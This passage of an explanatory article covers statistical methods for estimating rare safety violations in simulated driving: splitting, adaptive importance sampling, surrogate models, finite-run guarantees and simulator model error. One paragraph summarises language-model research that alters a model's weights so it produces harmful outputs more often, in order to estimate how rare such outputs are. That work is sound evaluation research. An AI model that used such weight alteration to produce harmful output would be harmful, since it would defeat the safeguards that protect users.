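| Beyond 0.32 m | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Beyond 0.58 m | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Beyond 0.77 m | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Beyond 0.93 m | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Beyond 1.00 m, the edge | 0.32 | 3.2 in 100,000 |

The violation probability is the product of the values in the middle column. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) approximates the relative variance of this estimate as the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) over the levels, where M is the number of runs at each level and pₖ is the probability of passing level k. Here the sum is 38/M, so a 10% error requires 3,800 runs per level, or 19,000 in total. The real number would be somewhat higher because the approximation ignores the dependence between levels.

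That is 40 times as many runs as importance sampling needed, but the engineer no longer has to know in advance which conditions lead to a violation. The program needs only a measure of progress towards the violation, and the rule's margin, d, provides one. If d is the distance to the nearest edge on either side, the passes kept at each level include drifts both left and right, so this method would probably find the second edge without the engineer's help.

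For a simulated drive, the program can save the complete state of the simulation when the car first crosses a level, then run several copies from that moment, each with new random gusts. This is called splitting. López and Azarbahram used it on a simulated wireless network, where a failure was a long delay that lasted at least five seconds. Their computing budget allowed 4,167 complete runs of plain simulation, too few to estimate a probability below about 2.4 in 10,000. With four levels and at least 100 attempts at each, splitting could in principle estimate probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million.

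That figure describes how small an estimate can be, not how accurate it is. The program could leave a level after 20 successes. By the paper's formulas, four difficult levels with 20 successes each give a relative error of about 50% and an upward bias of about 20%. An estimate like that is accurate enough to distinguish a violation rate of one in a million from one in 10,000, but not to show that a planner meets a limit when its true rate is just below it.

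Splitting also requires the car to approach the violation gradually. Suppose a car enters a closed lane because it has misread the cones. Passes slightly closer to the cones may be no more likely to end in a misreading, in which case the levels do not reduce the amount of simulation needed.

### Proposals that learn where to aim

When engineers don't know where the violations are, they can adapt the proposal distribution using the results of earlier runs. In the cross-entropy method, the program runs a batch of simulations sampled from a broad proposal, gives most weight to the runs that came closest to a violation, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. The method can converge on the first failure region it finds and miss others.

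Some recent methods are designed to prevent this. Helal and Elvira combine subset simulation with several proposals and reassign samples among them to spread the samples out. On a problem with four failure regions, their method found all four, while a competing method found only the two containing the most likely failures. Gao and Karniadakis start with a heavy-tailed proposal, which often produces extreme values, and gradually shift to a narrower one.

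Renganathan and Booth fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the simulator runs so far. For any set of inputs, the surrogate predicts the result and how uncertain that prediction is, and these give a probability of failure. The program chooses most of its next runs where this probability, weighted by how often such inputs occur, is high, and samples the rest from the real distribution of inputs. The final estimate combines a failure probability from a very large number of surrogate evaluations with a correction, from the simulator runs, for the places where the surrogate was wrong. In one test, the first five runs missed three of four failure regions, but the program had found all four after 45 runs.

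The table shows the rarest failure that each paper estimated.

| Method | Random inputs | Failure probability | Runs used | Plain runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helal and Elvira | 2 | 6.4 in 100,000 | About 12,000, for a 3.5% error | 1.6 million |
| Renganathan and Booth | 5 | 4.7 in a million | Fewer than 100 | 21 million |
| Gao and Karniadakis | 2 | About 2.5 in 10 billion | About 4,000, for a 9% spread | 400 billion |

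These savings are real, but the test problems are short formulas, such as the stress in a metal shaft under load. A driving scene has many more inputs, and a planner's behaviour can change abruptly when, say, its camera loses sight of a cone. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of inputs and assumes a reasonably smooth problem. They also prove that it eventually samples everywhere, but that may take a very large number of runs. In 500 runs, it draws at most about 150 samples from the real distribution, and the chance that any of these lands in a region with a probability of 3 in 100,000 is below 0.5%. Finding such a region in a realistic number of runs therefore depends on the surrogate pointing towards it.

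### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

The best-known application to driving is an earlier paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. In their simulations, the surrounding vehicles learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, and importance weights corrected for how rarely human drivers do this. To reduce the training noise that Liu and Feng describe, they removed uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on test tracks, and reported that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

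The size of that factor depends as much on how rare crashes are as on the method. Plain simulation needs runs in proportion to 1/p, while importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal needs roughly the same number however rare the event is. If the edge in the bend were five standard deviations away instead of four, importance sampling would take about 570 runs instead of 450, but its advantage over plain simulation would grow from a factor of 7,000 to about 600,000. Like a search, the method covers only what it can vary, which here is the behaviour of other drivers.

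Later work still reports rates rather than single failures, as TeraSim did for Autoware's planner. The estimators in the table above have yet to show similar efficiency gains on a complete driving system.

Research on language models now uses the same estimators, with a harmful output as the rare event. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that it produces the event more often, then correct for the change with importance weights. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the most verifiable tests, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The missed-region error can also occur here, because the altered model may produce the event by a few routes and neglect others. Yang and colleagues warn that the importance weights they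 observe cannot guarantee that no route was missed.

### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

An estimate that can be stable and wrong is a poor basis for a safety claim, so engineers would like an upper bound that holds even if the proposal is badly aimed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for defensive mixtures. Let Z be the average of the weighted results over N runs, V their sample variance and W the largest possible weight. If a share α of the runs comes from the aimed proposal and the rest from the real distribution, W is 1/(1 − α). Then, with confidence 1 − β,

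p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The middle term allows for variation in the observed weights. The last term allows for violations that the sample may have missed, so it grows with the largest weight such a violation could have.

Suppose that nine tenths of 450 runs in the bend are centred on the right-hand edge, so W is 10. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.19. The estimate is about 3 in 100,000, but the guarantee is only that the rate is below about 19%. This bound holds even if the engineer has overlooked the left edge. The gap between the two numbers measures how much the estimate relies on the proposal being well aimed.

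A tight guarantee takes many runs. W can't be less than 1, so at 95% confidence the last term is at least 8.6/N. Showing by this method that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 860,000 runs, even with an ideal proposal. By the rule of three, 300,000 plain runs without a violation would be enough. Importance sampling can still need fewer runs than plain simulation when plain runs would include some violations and the engineer wants a bound close to the true rate, because the bound then depends mainly on the scatter.

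Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on two failures of that more common kind. In the first, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights and failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, their bound at 99.9999% confidence was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the standard bound from plain simulation. In the second, a car followed another under cruise control, and they collided in 0.845% of runs. Both rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate in the bend.

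The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The runs must be independent, and the proposal must be fixed before they begin, so runs used to choose the proposal can't count towards the bound. The engineer must be able to calculate both densities for every run, which is hard for a scene with dozens of interacting road users. The check for whether a run failed must be correct. The bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator, under the distribution of situations the engineer supplied.

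### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

The cruise-control test illustrates that last assumption. Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of starting positions and speeds from which a car braking at 8 m/s² would always avoid a collision. They then simulated the same set with braking at 3 m/s² and got the collision rate of 0.845%. An engineer who used only the first model would have estimated a rate of zero, no matter how many simulations they ran.

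Running more simulations reduces sampling error, which is the difference between an estimate and the simulator's true rate, but not model error, which is the difference between the simulator's true rate and the rate on the road. For rare events, model error can easily be larger. If the standard deviation of the drift in the bend is really 0.275 metres instead of 0.25, the violation rate is 4.4 times as high. If it is 0.225 metres, the rate is about a seventh as high. A 10% mistake in this one input therefore causes a far larger error than the 10% sampling error that the 450 runs were meant to achieve. To keep this one source of model error to 10%, engineers would have to know the standard deviation to within about 0.6%, which takes about 14,000 measured passes on a real road.

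Even that assumes the drift is normally distributed all the way to the edge. Suppose that one pass in 1,000 meets standing water, which triples the standard deviation. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.4%, but the violation rate almost quadruples, to 12 in 100,000. In 10,000 real passes, about ten would drift more than 0.77 metres to the right without the water, and the water would add only one or two more, so nobody would be likely to notice its effect.

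If engineers are unsure how often situations occur, they can recalculate the weights with a different f without running new simulations. For example, they can use the same 450 runs to estimate the violation rate for a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.275 metres. Reporting the whole range of estimates is more honest than reporting a single figure with a small sampling error. Recalculation doesn't help if the simulator gets the car's response wrong. If simulated rain looks different from real rain in the planner's camera images, the planner may steer differently than it would in real rain, and each run may have the wrong outcome.

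### How realistic simulators are

Developers increasingly use learned world models in place of hand-written simulators. Zeng and Dong (2026) survey this work in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* and note that purely synthetic simulators leave a considerable gap between simulated and real driving. But many learned models generate each moment from the previous ones, so small errors accumulate and a long simulation becomes implausible. Zeng and Dong also stress that better-looking video, or more accurate prediction of recorded drives, doesn't necessarily make a planner safer once its own actions affect what happens. Realistic video is therefore a poor reason to trust a violation rate estimated with a learned model.

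A simulator that learns from recordings can underestimate the rate of rare violations, because the recordings contain few or none of them. The two existing world models in the University of Wisconsin–Madison study missed about nine in ten real collisions. Even with no other errors, a collision rate estimated in such a simulator would be about a tenth of the true rate.

False alarms could bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and by more. Suppose the false-alarm rates in that study, 2% and 8%, held for ordinary traffic, where perhaps one scene in 10,000 ends in a collision. The simulated collision rate would then be about 200 or 800 times too high, and almost all the simulated collisions would be artefacts. An importance sampler targeting collisions would concentrate on those artefacts, because they are the easiest collisions to find.

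López and Azarbahram offer some evidence that a learned simulator can estimate the probability of rare events accurately. They trained one on 20,000 runs of their network simulator. Because a learned simulator may reproduce average behaviour but miss the rare paths that lead to failure, they gave it extra examples of stretches where the network was close to failing. Its estimated failure probabilities then closely followed those of the original simulator over a range of traffic loads. But the original simulator supplied both the training data and the probabilities used for comparison. For real road traffic, nobody knows the true probabilities, and recordings of careful drivers contain few near-failures to use as extra examples.

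Engineers can still check part of the estimate against real driving by counting how often cars drift past the first three levels used in splitting. In 10,000 real passes through the bend, the simulator predicts that cars will drift more than 0.32 metres to the right about 1,000 times, more than 0.58 metres about 100 times and more than 0.77 metres about ten times. If the real counts match, the road data support the first three factors in the product, and only the last two rely on the simulator alone. If the fleet instead records 40 drifts beyond 0.77 metres, the simulator's violation rate is probably too low as well. Engineers can learn this without any car having left the road.
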